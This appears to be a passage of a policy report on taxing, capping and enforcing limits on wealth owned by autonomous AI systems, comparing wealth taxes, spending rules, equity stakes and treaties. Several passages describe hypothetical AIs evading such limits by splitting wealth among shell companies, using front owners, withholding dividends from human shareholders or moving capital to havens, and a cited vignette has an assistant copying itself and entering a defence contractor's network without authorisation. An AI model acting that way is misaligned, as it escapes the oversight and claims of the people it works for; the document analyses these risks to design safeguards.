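| Fixed share of AI earnings | Slows AI wealth and adds to human income | AIs and the companies that build them |
| Universal basic capital | Adds to human wealth and makes it harder to spend | People |

The effect of a tax is the easiest to calculate, and it gives a yardstick for the other rules.

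### The tax that keeps the AI share constant

Suppose AIs pay a yearly tax of τ on their wealth, out of money they would otherwise have reinvested. AI wealth then grows at s_A·r − τ. If people or their government spend the revenue, human wealth still grows at s_H·r, and the AI share stays constant when

τ = (s_A − s_H)r

With saving rates of 99% and 70% and a 10% return, that is 2.9% a year.

The rate can be lower if people receive the revenue and save it. Let x be the AIs' share of all wealth. The tax then gives people τA a year, which raises the growth rate of their wealth by τA/H, or τx/(1 − x). Setting the two growth rates equal gives

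τ = (s_A − s_H)r(1 − x)

When AIs own half of all wealth, this comes to 1.45% at a 10% return. The rate is lower because each dollar now increases human wealth as well as reducing AI wealth. If people saved only 70% of the payments, as they do with their other income, the rate would have to be 1.7%.

| Return | Revenue spent | Saved, AIs own 10% | Saved, AIs own half | Saved, AIs own 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
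| 5% | 1.45% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.45% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 4.35% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 29% | 26% | 14.5% | 2.9% |

The low rates in the last column would only keep people's share of all wealth at a tenth. At a 10% return, a 2.9% tax would bring that share back to half in about 31 years if people saved all the revenue.

How much a tax slows growth also depends on whether people spend or save the revenue. If AIs own half of all wealth and the return is 10%, total wealth grows by 8.45% a year without a tax, rising towards 9.9% as the AI share increases. With a tax, growth falls to 7% if people spend the revenue. If they save it, growth stays at 8.45%, and the only loss is the later rise towards 9.9%. Human wealth then grows 5.4-fold in 20 years, compared with 4.1-fold without the tax.

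### Taxing wealth or taxing income

If saving rates are fixed, a wealth tax that keeps the AI share of wealth constant has to rise with the return on capital, but a tax on capital income does not. A capital income tax of 29% keeps the share constant at any return if people spend the revenue. If they save the revenue and AIs own half of all wealth, 14.5% is enough.

The opposite is true if owners spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, as they do with logarithmic utility. A 4% wealth tax then closes the four-point gap between AIs with a discount rate of 1% and people with a rate of 5%, whatever the return on capital, while the income tax needed falls steeply as the return rises. Nobody knows which spending pattern would fit AIs better, so a law that permanently fixed either tax rate could turn out far too weak or too harsh.

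Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a tax for AI systems that own capital. In their model, a single AI entity owns all capital and spends part of its output on its own goals. The government cannot tax that part, and people live entirely on a tax on the rest. A higher tax now leaves less capital to tax later. If both people and the AI have logarithmic utility, the best annual tax is a share of the AI's capital equal to people's discount rate, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%, regardless of the return on capital or the AI's patience.

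The best rate is higher if people gain less from being much richer later. With a θ of 2 and a 20% return, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11%. By the same formula, the rate would be about 31% at a 100% return, since people who will soon be very rich have little reason to wait.

This tax is designed to maximise what people get to enjoy over time, not to protect their share. People in the model never own anything, and their income depends on a government that keeps collecting the tax and paying it out. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that corporate income tax could be a starting point, because it already applies to legal entities that are not human. It would need changes, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest. Together, these deductions roughly exempt the normal return on capital, which would be most of an AI owner's income.

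Another proposal is to tax economic rents, meaning returns above what an owner needs to make an investment worthwhile. Land rent is the standard example, and monopoly profits are another. A government could in principle take almost all of an AI's rents without reducing how much the AI invests, though it is hard to tell rents from rewards for taking risks.

### A ban or a ceiling

A bill before Ohio's legislature would ban AI systems from owning property, which would leave no AI-held wealth to tax. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) rejects legal personhood for AI and proposes a tax on the companies that benefit from its work. Every AI agent or robot would have a digital "passport" recording what it does. A ledger would divide the value of each task among human labour, software, robots, data and capital, and the company that benefits would owe the tax.

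A ban on AI ownership legally keeps the human share of wealth at 100%, but it would not by itself give shareholders control of an AI-run company or stop owners from paying an AI an informal salary that it could save. *How to Count AIs* expresses little concern about AI-run companies because people would still vote, choose their representatives and regulate AI.

Windfall Trust objects that a ban would slow growth. But the break-even calculation showed that slower growth would make people poorer only if AI ownership would have raised the return they earn.

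A ceiling would let AIs own property up to a limit. If the limit applied to each AI separately, copying would defeat it, because 100,000 copies with $1 million each would together own $100 billion. A limit on the combined wealth of all AIs would avoid this. It could be set as a fixed share of total wealth or as a fixed sum. With a fixed sum, the AI share would gradually vanish as human wealth grew.

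A ceiling on AIs' share of total wealth works like the share-stabilising tax, but with a rate that adjusts automatically. At a 10% return, AIs that had reached a ceiling of 10% of total wealth would have to give up 2.6% of their wealth every year if people saved what they received, or 2.9% if the AIs spent it on things that left no lasting wealth. A ceiling doesn't require estimating the return or the saving rates in advance, but it does require measuring AI wealth every year.

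The closest existing proposal limits machines instead of their owners. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Larsen and co-authors that Growiec and colleagues describe, countries cap total production of robots and computing hardware. Companies bid for permits to build them and can trade the permits freely, and every citizen gets a dividend from the sales. The cap would slow growth for everyone because it restricts the main kind of capital in an automated economy. It also wouldn't protect the human share of wealth on its own, because AIs with money could buy the permits. A government could adapt the scheme by reserving most permits for people or for funds they own.

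### Making AIs spend

Trammell and Patel suggest extending the payout rule for foundations to rich individuals. If the government confiscates whatever an owner fails to spend, they describe such a spending minimum as a "somewhat ham-fisted" 100% tax on saving above some level. It is appealing because it is simple and politicians need not call it a tax.

A rule requiring AIs that own capital to spend at least 30% of their income would lower their saving rate to 70%, the same as people's, at any rate of return. If the minimum were set as a share of wealth instead, it would have to be 3% at a 10% return and 30% at a 100% return. If AIs really used up what they spent, the rule would slow growth about as much as a tax whose revenue people spend.

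But an AI might comply by buying more computing power. The AI in the earlier accounting example, which spent 40% of its income on electricity and on chips to think with, would already meet a 30% minimum if the law counted both as spending. People would gain only as workers and shareholders of the companies that sold it the chips and power, and the AI could later sell the chips or rent them out. Trammell and Patel foresee a milder version of this problem among people, some of whom would "spend" on research. The problem is much worse for an AI because computing power may be both its preferred form of consumption and the most productive asset it can buy.

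Lawmakers could count only gifts to people and payments for human work toward the required amount. That amount would then be lower, because the money would add to human wealth. If AIs owned half of all wealth and people saved 70% of what they received, 17% of AI income would be enough. The rule would then work like a tax, except that the AIs could choose who got the money.

Trammell and Patel think a maximum spending rate might be needed to stop poorer people from permanently running down the assets they and their heirs will live on. If such a rule raised people's saving rate from 70% to 90%, the tax needed at a 10% return would fall from 2.9% to 0.9%.

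### Making AI entities end

Inheritance tax never comes due if the owner never dies. A law could instead give every AI entity a fixed lifespan, after which its assets would go to the public. An entity that began with 1% of the world's wealth would reach about 4% after 50 years at a 10% return, and 15% after 100 years. At a 100% return, a lifespan of five years would give the same protection as 50 years at 10%.

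Trammell and Patel propose taxing large inheritances heavily and subsidising small ones. This proposal concerns families, but it is their closest to a rule on wealth held by AI entities. They expect it to discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would, because people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. Around half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live long enough to use.

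An AI with a fixed closing date and no interest in what happened afterwards would spend all its wealth by that date, leaving nothing for the public to inherit. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 1%, it would spend 2.5% of its wealth a year with 50 years left and 10.5% with ten years left, compared with 1% if it had no closing date. An AI that did care about the future would try to give everything to a younger AI just before it closed. A lifespan rule would therefore have to cover gifts too, and it would work mainly by making AIs spend sooner.

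### Why a consumption tax misses an owner who rarely spends

Many economists prefer taxing consumption to taxing capital, and Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes as long as people do most of the world's consuming. A constant tax rate on all spending gives nobody a reason to spend sooner rather than later, so it doesn't discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States could replace all its current taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5%.

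Suppose an AI and a person each own $100 million, earn 10% a year and pay a tax on their spending. The AI spends 1% of its income, or $100,000 including the tax, and pays about $27,000 in tax, while the person spends $3 million and pays about $818,000. The AI's tax is 0.027% of its wealth, roughly a hundredth of the 2.9% needed to keep its share of wealth from rising.

In theory, a permanent consumption tax is equivalent to a single tax on existing wealth, because wealth is only useful for spending and the government eventually taxes that spending. The AI and the person therefore owe the same fraction of their fortunes in present value. But the person owes half of that amount within 23 years, while the AI takes 693 years to pay half of its own. In the meantime, the AI's wealth compounds untaxed. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax is efficient, but note that all capital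 would still end up with the highest savers.

A progressive consumption tax would charge big spenders a higher rate, but an owner could put off spending until a government lowered it. An AI that expected to last for centuries could wait longer than people are willing to.

Taxes on AI services face a related difficulty. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax, a surcharge on the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every dollar it billed. The revenue would go to the country where people use the model rather than the one where it runs, which would help countries with no AI industry of their own. Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else, to avoid slowing investment.

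An AI that owns capital would escape both parts of that design. Most of its computing would count as business use, and if it ran on its own chips, it would buy no tokens. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem and intend the tax only for the period when people are still the main consumers. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments would have to tax AI capital directly once AIs use much of the economy's output for their own purposes.

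### A claim on what AIs earn

Windfall Trust's idea of giving developers a share of what their AI systems earn could be extended to citizens. Holding the human share steady would require about 30% of AI income. Developers would need much less than that, and the rest could go to the public.

The government could also take its claim in shares instead of cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes one such idea to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argue for taxes that give the public part-ownership of AI companies. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, supports a tax paid in the same classes of shares that a company's investors already hold. A company could then no longer report large profits to shareholders and none to the tax agency, because the government would be a shareholder too.

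According to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the biggest AI companies issue new shares to a public trust until it owns 50% of them, a stake worth an estimated $7 trillion. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million. Slack-Jorgensen, writing for New York's society of accountants, reports that Sanders wants the trust to make annual payments to Americans.

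These plans are for companies that people own, so the shares would come from other people and the human share of wealth would stay the same. If AIs owned the companies, the plans would protect the human share better than a cash payment of similar size. Suppose AIs own half of all wealth, all of it in companies, and a public trust receives half of the shares in those companies. The AI share of wealth drops to 25%. It then rises again because the companies reinvest more than people do, but it can never pass 50%, because the trust's shares grow in value as fast as the AIs' shares.

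That protection lasts only while the trust keeps its shares. LPE Project sees regular sales as one way to raise revenue. If AIs bought the shares and people spent the proceeds, selling 3% of the stake every year would halve it in 23 years.

According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*, the policy analyst Tad DeHaven objects to the proposal because he doubts the government could neutrally buy from, investigate and prosecute AI companies that it partly owned. He also rejects the comparison with Norway's and Alaska's funds, because those grew out of natural resources that the governments already controlled.

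If the government takes shares from their owners, the effect on growth depends on what owners expect next. Taking shares once, without warning, leaves the return on future investment unchanged. But Patel asked why anyone would invest in Anthropic or Intel if the government might keep taking more. Trammell replied that how a government raises money and how it hands out the benefits are separate questions. He would prefer that the government collect a broad tax and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone at the market price.

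### Universal basic capital

Trammell's suggestion is a form of universal basic capital. In another version, by Garman (2025), large companies would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue an equal number of "supershares" to everyone. Growiec and colleagues add the condition that nobody should be able to sell their stake or accumulate other people's. Otherwise the stakes would soon end up with the highest savers.

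This condition also affects the tax needed to keep the AI share constant. In the earlier example, the tax has to be 2.9% if the government hands out the revenue in cash and people spend it. If it hands out shares that nobody can sell, 1.45% is enough when AIs own half, as long as the companies keep reinvesting or people save the dividends. Spreading human wealth more evenly doesn't by itself take anything from AIs, so universal basic capital works best as a way to use the revenue from another rule.

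Imas likes that a shareholder has a property right, whereas someone living on a monthly government payment depends on whoever wins the next election. One drawback he sees is that a stake in companies takes years to produce much income, so it wouldn't help people who lose their jobs six months from now. The other is that the government would have to choose the assets. Patel asked what would happen if it gave everyone shares in Anthropic but an obscure robotics company then took over the market. Buying the whole market would reduce this risk, but not for companies that outsiders can't invest in.

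### How Growiec and colleagues rank the policies

In their September 2026 survey, Growiec and colleagues compare these policies using the model described earlier. After full automation, software can quickly fill whatever hardware exists, so hardware is the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all income. The table shows their results for long-run inequality among people, assuming the government divides any revenue equally.

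| Policy | Ownership of capital | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | More equal |
| Tax on capital, computing hardware or robots | No change | More equal |
| Permits to build hardware and robots | No change | More equal |
| Tax on energy or land | No change | Somewhat more equal |
| Consumption tax | No change | Somewhat more equal |
| Token tax | No change | No change |

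Universal basic capital ranks first because it is the only policy that changes who owns capital. Capital owners are also expected to resist a tax more, by hiding wealth, moving it abroad or lobbying for smaller payments. The token tax ranks last because it applies to software, whose share of income falls towards zero. If that share fell from 10% to 1%, a 30% tax would raise 0.3% of all income instead of 3%.

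The token tax does better in the short run, when a few companies earn most of the income from AI software. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

This ranking assumes that people own the capital. The model treats AI owners like foreign ones, so as AIs take more of the capital income, measured inequality among people perversely falls. People become poorer, but the income they lose is the most unequally distributed kind. A policy could therefore score well in the table while the human share of wealth collapsed. If AIs owned 80% of capital, a universal basic capital scheme that covered only human property would divide the remaining 20%.

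The comparison with foreigners also suggests taxing AI owners' income at its source. In Wossnig's simulation, a wealth tax on a country's residents can't stop capital ownership from moving abroad, because the new owners aren't residents. Only a tax collected where the income arises, such as a withholding tax on licence fees, applies to them. A tax on human wealth would likewise miss AI owners and could even speed up the fall in humans' share of capital, so the government would have to collect from the companies and data centres that pay the AIs.

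### Would a capital tax hurt the people it is meant to help?

Trammell and Patel argue that a steep, progressive and preferably worldwide tax on capital will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing without limit after full automation. Full automation would also remove one of the usual reasons for taxing the rich lightly, because the economy would no longer need to reward people for working hard or starting companies. Taxes on land and other natural resources wouldn't slow growth, but they can't raise more than those resources earn, which is little today. A tax that only evened out incomes would leave a few owners in control of all production, and so with most of the power.

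They concede that the tax, by discouraging saving, would permanently lower growth in an AK economy, where saving itself drives growth. In rich countries today, growth comes mainly from better technology, so a lower saving rate does it little lasting harm.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. He assumes that savers stop adding to their capital if their after-tax return falls below a certain level. A tax then shrinks the capital stock until the pre-tax return rises enough to restore that level. Owners who keep their capital earn the same after-tax return as before, but workers earn less because they have fewer machines to work with.

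A tax on capital income can reduce wages by more than it raises in revenue. Suppose savers require a 4% return after tax, capital receives a third of output and depreciates by 5% a year, and the government takes half of all capital income. The return before tax then has to rise to 8%, which in the long run leaves 42% less capital and cuts wages by 17%. The tax raises about 8.5% of the original output, but workers lose 11% of it, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

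Albrecht points out that international agreement wouldn't solve this, because people can avoid even a worldwide tax by saving less. He also sees a contradiction in Trammell and Patel's position, since inequality explodes in their argument only if capital multiplies quickly and moves easily, but the same qualities make capital hard to tax. He adds that the decades before full automation matter more for policy than full automation itself.

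His objection is convincing while production needs workers. It is much weaker in an AK economy, where there are hardly any wages to cut and the return doesn't rise when capital becomes scarcer. Owners then bear the tax themselves, and growth slows. An AI owner may also be less able to avoid the tax by saving less. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the AI spends the same fraction of its resources at any tax rate, and an AI with little to buy would have no use for its money except saving it. An AI with a very low θ would react much more strongly. At a θ of 0.5, each percentage point of wealth tax would slow its growth by two points unless it was already saving everything.

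A tax on AI owners alone would still leave wage earners worse off during the transition than they would be without it. In the earlier example, an AI with a discount rate of 1% bought all the capital from people with a rate of 5%, and its saving raised wages by 29%. An 80% tax on the AI's capital income would have prevented both. People as a group would have lost little, because the higher wages only slightly outweighed the capital income they gave up. But capital owners would have kept their capital, while wage earners would have missed the raise. The government couldn't have used the tax to compensate them, because an AI that never accumulated much would have paid very little.

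## Could limits on AI wealth be enforced?

Most rules for taxing or capping AI wealth work only if a government can tell which wealth belongs to AIs, and some also depend on how much each AI has. AIs are harder to count than people, who each have one body, because an AI can copy itself in seconds. An AI could also move its money to a country with no limit.

### Where one AI ends and another begins

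The legal paper *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, opens with a person who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself. The copies work with a rival company's model and a group of cheap open models. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive to ask about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the rest were one actor or dozens.

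A limit on each AI's wealth would require a rule for what counts as one AI, and counting copies of a model would not be enough. Two copies may pursue different goals because their users gave them different instructions, while models from different companies may work towards the same goal. An AI may also last for years while its developer gradually replaces its model, instructions and memory. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the useful unit is a group of AIs with a shared, coherent set of goals. But nobody can yet reliably identify those goals by examining a model's internals, and behaviour can be misleading.

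AI systems that share the same goals can be compared to twins who don't care which of them gets what she wants. If a court is about to seize one twin's money, she gives it to the other. A limit on each twin's wealth would fail in the same way.

Suppose an AI with $1 billion has to pay a yearly tax of 2.9% on everything above $10 million. It owes $28.7 million. If it moves the money into 100 companies that own $10 million each, it owes nothing. Even if each company cost $5,000 a year to maintain, the AI would save over $28 million a year.

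Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage AIs from forming a new company for every copy, and point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would gain nothing by doing so, whereas an AI would have a strong reason to split its wealth among many companies if each could stay below a tax threshold. A flat tax with no threshold would remove that reason, because splitting would not change the total tax.

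### Human owners and AI managers

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. By law, identifiable people would own it, but AIs would run it:

1. A person registers the company and discloses its owners. Any later change of ownership takes effect only when it enters the public record.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a private key, which lets it sign for the company.
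3. The manager gives other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100.
4. Anyone who deals with one of these AIs checks its digital certificate against a public registry, which takes a fraction of a second.

An AI's act counts as the company's only if there is a valid certificate. The certificate is sufficient even if the manager gave the permission to a disloyal AI.

The registry would provide what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from each AI's actions to a responsible human. They also want thick identity, the division of AIs into lasting actors with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They expect this to develop without anyone inspecting the AIs. A manager that shared its key with an AI with other goals would risk losing the company's money, so it would share control only with AIs it trusted. Companies that chose badly would run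 out of money for computing power and close.

Thin identity would be more useful for limiting wealth. A government could add up the wealth of all the A-corps belonging to one person and tax the total, so splitting an A-corp would not lower the tax. Thick identity would not prevent splitting, because two companies with identical goals would have no reason to merge if staying separate kept each below a wealth ceiling.

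Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer prefers an anonymous partner. They would make registration compulsory for AIs that act in public and require businesses to check certificates, much as banks check their customers' identities. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm.

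They also address the worry that successful A-corps would become an AI oligarchy. They argue that someone has to receive the income from automation, and without A-corps it might go to the few companies that own the best AI. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could let A-corps grow only as they proved trustworthy. Such taxes might also do less damage than taxes on people, because AIs may not value leisure and so may not work less when taxed.

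The comparison with today's AI companies is fair, but the point about leisure does not address outsaving, where the question is whether a tax reduces saving. The reply also depends on governments being able to collect the tax and on human owners having some real power over their companies.

### Shareholders who never get a dividend

On paper, an A-corp does not dilute human wealth, and *How to Count AIs* notes that its owner could take all of its assets as dividends and close it. But if the AI manager has the only key, the owner cannot pay herself a dividend without the AI's signature.

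The data-centre company in the earlier example had $800 million of equity and a yearly profit of $80 million. Suppose it pays out 1% of its profit and reinvests the rest. Its shareholders get $0.8 million in the first year, and the payments grow by 9.9% a year. Investors who wanted a 10% return and were certain of the payments would still value the company at $800 million, because nearly all of the value is in the distant future. If they saw a 2% chance each year that the payments would stop for good, they would value it at only

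0.8 / (0.10 + 0.02 − 0.099) ≈ $38 million.

If the company paid out half of its profit, the same risk would reduce its value to only $571 million. Heavy reinvestment makes the value of ownership much more sensitive to doubt about control. The company's accounts would still show $800 million of human wealth.

The law could let registered owners cancel an AI manager's key at any time and appoint another manager. This would work best for a company with one attentive owner. A million small shareholders would struggle to agree on when to use the power. They could more easily enforce a compulsory dividend, because anyone can see when a payment is missing.

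### Front owners

An AI that wanted to keep its wealth could pay somebody to pose as the owner. This would be risky, because the front owner would have legal title and could keep the money. The more the AI saved, the more tempting taking it would become. An AI with the only key to an A-corp would be fairly safe, since the front owner couldn't spend anything without that key. A second advantage of letting registered owners replace the key is that every front owner could then take over the company.

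Governments already try to find the people behind companies by keeping registers of beneficial owners. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) sets out the EU's rules, under which a beneficial owner must be a human being who owns at least 25% of a company or otherwise controls it. Companies must report changes within 28 days and check their information every year. If a bank cannot find such a person behind a customer, it must record that fact and identify the senior managers instead.

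These records could help locate AI-controlled companies, because an AI can never count as the beneficial owner. But one person willing to act as a front owner would be enough to hide such a company. Five people with 20% each would also fall below the ownership threshold, though the authorities might still find that one of them controlled the company. To enforce a wealth limit, a government would also need to know the value of what the owners hold, which a register of owners does not record.

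### The retreat from ownership registers

The EU required its members to set up registers in 2015 and opened them to the public in 2018. In November 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled that unrestricted public access interfered too much with owners' rights, according to its press release *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022). Malta then shut journalists out. They regained regular access only in April 2026, according to the Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation's *Transparency win* (2026).

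New EU rules assume that journalists and anti-corruption groups have a legitimate reason to consult the registers of company owners, but not every country has put this into practice. The data company Kyckr tested the 27 registers in July and August 2026 and reports in *EU UBO register access for obliged entities* that people outside the EU could use only 12 of them.

The United States has gone further. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that American companies would never have to report their owners to the federal database, and that the Treasury would delete what American owners had already reported. Foreign companies that do business in the country must still report their foreign owners. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports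 that twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the change, and that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

There was little chance to test whether the database was useful. A government audit found that the Treasury had limited even other federal agencies' access to it, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*. Banks must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts, and Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* calls this the main remaining source of information about who owns American companies. The Treasury also plans to change this requirement for banks.

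The American retreat from ownership reporting would weaken a limit on AI wealth more than the European retreat from public access. European tax authorities don't depend on public access, although outsiders can help them by spotting false entries. In the United States, the information itself may disappear. *How to Count AIs* cites the American reporting law as an example of how to require identifiable human owners. The Treasury justified abandoning that law as relief for millions of small businesses. A registry only for AI-run companies would burden fewer people at first, but it would give those companies a reason to pretend that humans ran them.

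### How fast capital could leave

A tax on AI wealth in one country would encourage AIs to invest in another. They could leave their existing factories and data centres in place until they wore out, and build new ones abroad.

Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing capital in place but puts all new investment in the other country. They say the other country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax after around a decade at a 5% return, or after no more than a year at a 100% return.

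They assume that the old capital hardly depreciates. If it loses a fraction d of its value each year and the investor replaces it abroad, the time is

ln 1.5 / (r + d).

| Yearly depreciation | 5% return | 30% return | 100% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 16 months | 5 months |
| 10% | 2.7 years | 12 months | 4 months |
| 30%, as estimated for AI chips | 14 months | 8 months | 4 months |

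Capital flight could therefore be fast for AI chips, even at today's returns. Trammell and Patel expect depreciation to rise further as equipment becomes more complex. They also say that automated factories could be built almost anywhere, because they would not need skilled workers nearby. Some might eventually operate in international waters or in space, where no country could tax them.

Other countries can punish a tax haven today because its economy is usually small. Its output depends on its population, so sanctions hurt the haven much more than they hurt the rest of the world. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation could reverse this. A country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others combined and become strong enough to threaten anyone who tried to sanction it.

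In an extreme case, a haven starts with 1% of the world's capital, and owners everywhere reinvest all their income there. If capital elsewhere doesn't depreciate, the haven would hold more than half of the world's capital after about 14 years at a 5% return, a little over two years at 30%, and eight months at 100%. Real growth would be slower because the haven would need enough power stations, ports and land, but sanctions would still have to start early to work.

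Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and help governments commit to punishing those who break them, though they call this hope tenuous.

### Taxing without counting AIs

A government that cannot identify AI owners can still identify people, so it could tax all capital income at one rate and divide the revenue equally among its human residents. Suppose AIs and people each earn $100 billion. A 17% tax on AIs alone gives people $17 billion. The same tax on everyone raises $34 billion, half of it from people. In both cases, people end up with $117 billion and AIs with $83 billion. At the saving rates used earlier, this keeps the AIs' share constant.

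This tax would not require an AI registry or a definition of an AI. Splitting a company would not reduce its tax bill, and a front owner could collect only one person's payment. If the government taxed profits where companies earned them, AI managers could not avoid the tax by refusing to pay dividends. Human owners who paid more than they received would have a reason to oppose it. The rate might also have to be a little higher than 17%, because the tax would move money from rich people to poorer people, who save less of it.

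| Rule | What the government has to know | How owners could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for each AI | Where one AI ends and another begins | Splitting |
| Ceiling for each human owner of AI-run companies | True owners and company values | Front owners |
| Flat tax on all profits, shared among people | Profits and the number of people | Investing abroad |
| Levy on data centres | Their location and capacity | Building abroad, or owning other assets |
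| Tax on sales to people | Sales | Trading with other AIs |

A levy on data centres would also require little information, because a large data centre is hard to hide and uses a lot of electricity. But it would miss AIs that invested in farmland or shares and rented a few chips to run on. Computing power may be more useful as leverage than as something to tax. Arbel and colleagues suggest denying access to computing power and the American market to companies that flee to countries with lax rules. An AI that was unregistered or hadn't paid its taxes could not then run in any participating country. The threat would weaken once a haven had enough chips and customers of its own.

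Taxes on sales to people need the least cooperation from other countries, because customers rarely move abroad to reduce an AI's taxes. But these taxes don't cover sales between AIs.

### What the global minimum tax shows about treaties

The global minimum tax on corporate profits is the closest existing model for a treaty. According to Accounting Times' *US wins preferential treatment under 'side-by-side' OECD global minimum tax rules* (2026), a partnership of 147 countries created the tax, which sets a minimum rate of 15%.

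The 15% global minimum tax on corporate profits can work without every country taking part. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving exemptions aside, it owes another $10 million. The country where the company earned the profit can collect this. If that country doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country therefore can't save the company money by refusing to collect the $10 million, so it has a reason to collect it.

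In January 2026, negotiators weakened this arrangement. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that neither the home-country rule nor the backup rule now applies to groups with an American parent, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. The countries where these groups earn their profits can still collect the extra tax, and Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, expects such local taxes to become the main way of enforcing the minimum. But a low-tax country can once again offer American companies a lower tax bill by not collecting the extra tax, though they still owe any tax due at home. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges still prefer the compromise to abandoning the tax.

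A similar treaty for AI wealth would also need a way to cover AIs that split their wealth among small companies. The minimum tax applies only to groups with a yearly revenue of at least €750 million, and it treats companies as one group when they have a common parent. AIs with the same goals could run thousands of smaller companies with no common parent, and none would owe the tax. Removing the threshold would solve this, but every small business with a foreign branch would then have to follow the rules too. Limiting the treaty to AI-run companies would spare those businesses, but tax authorities would then have to find out which companies were run by AIs.
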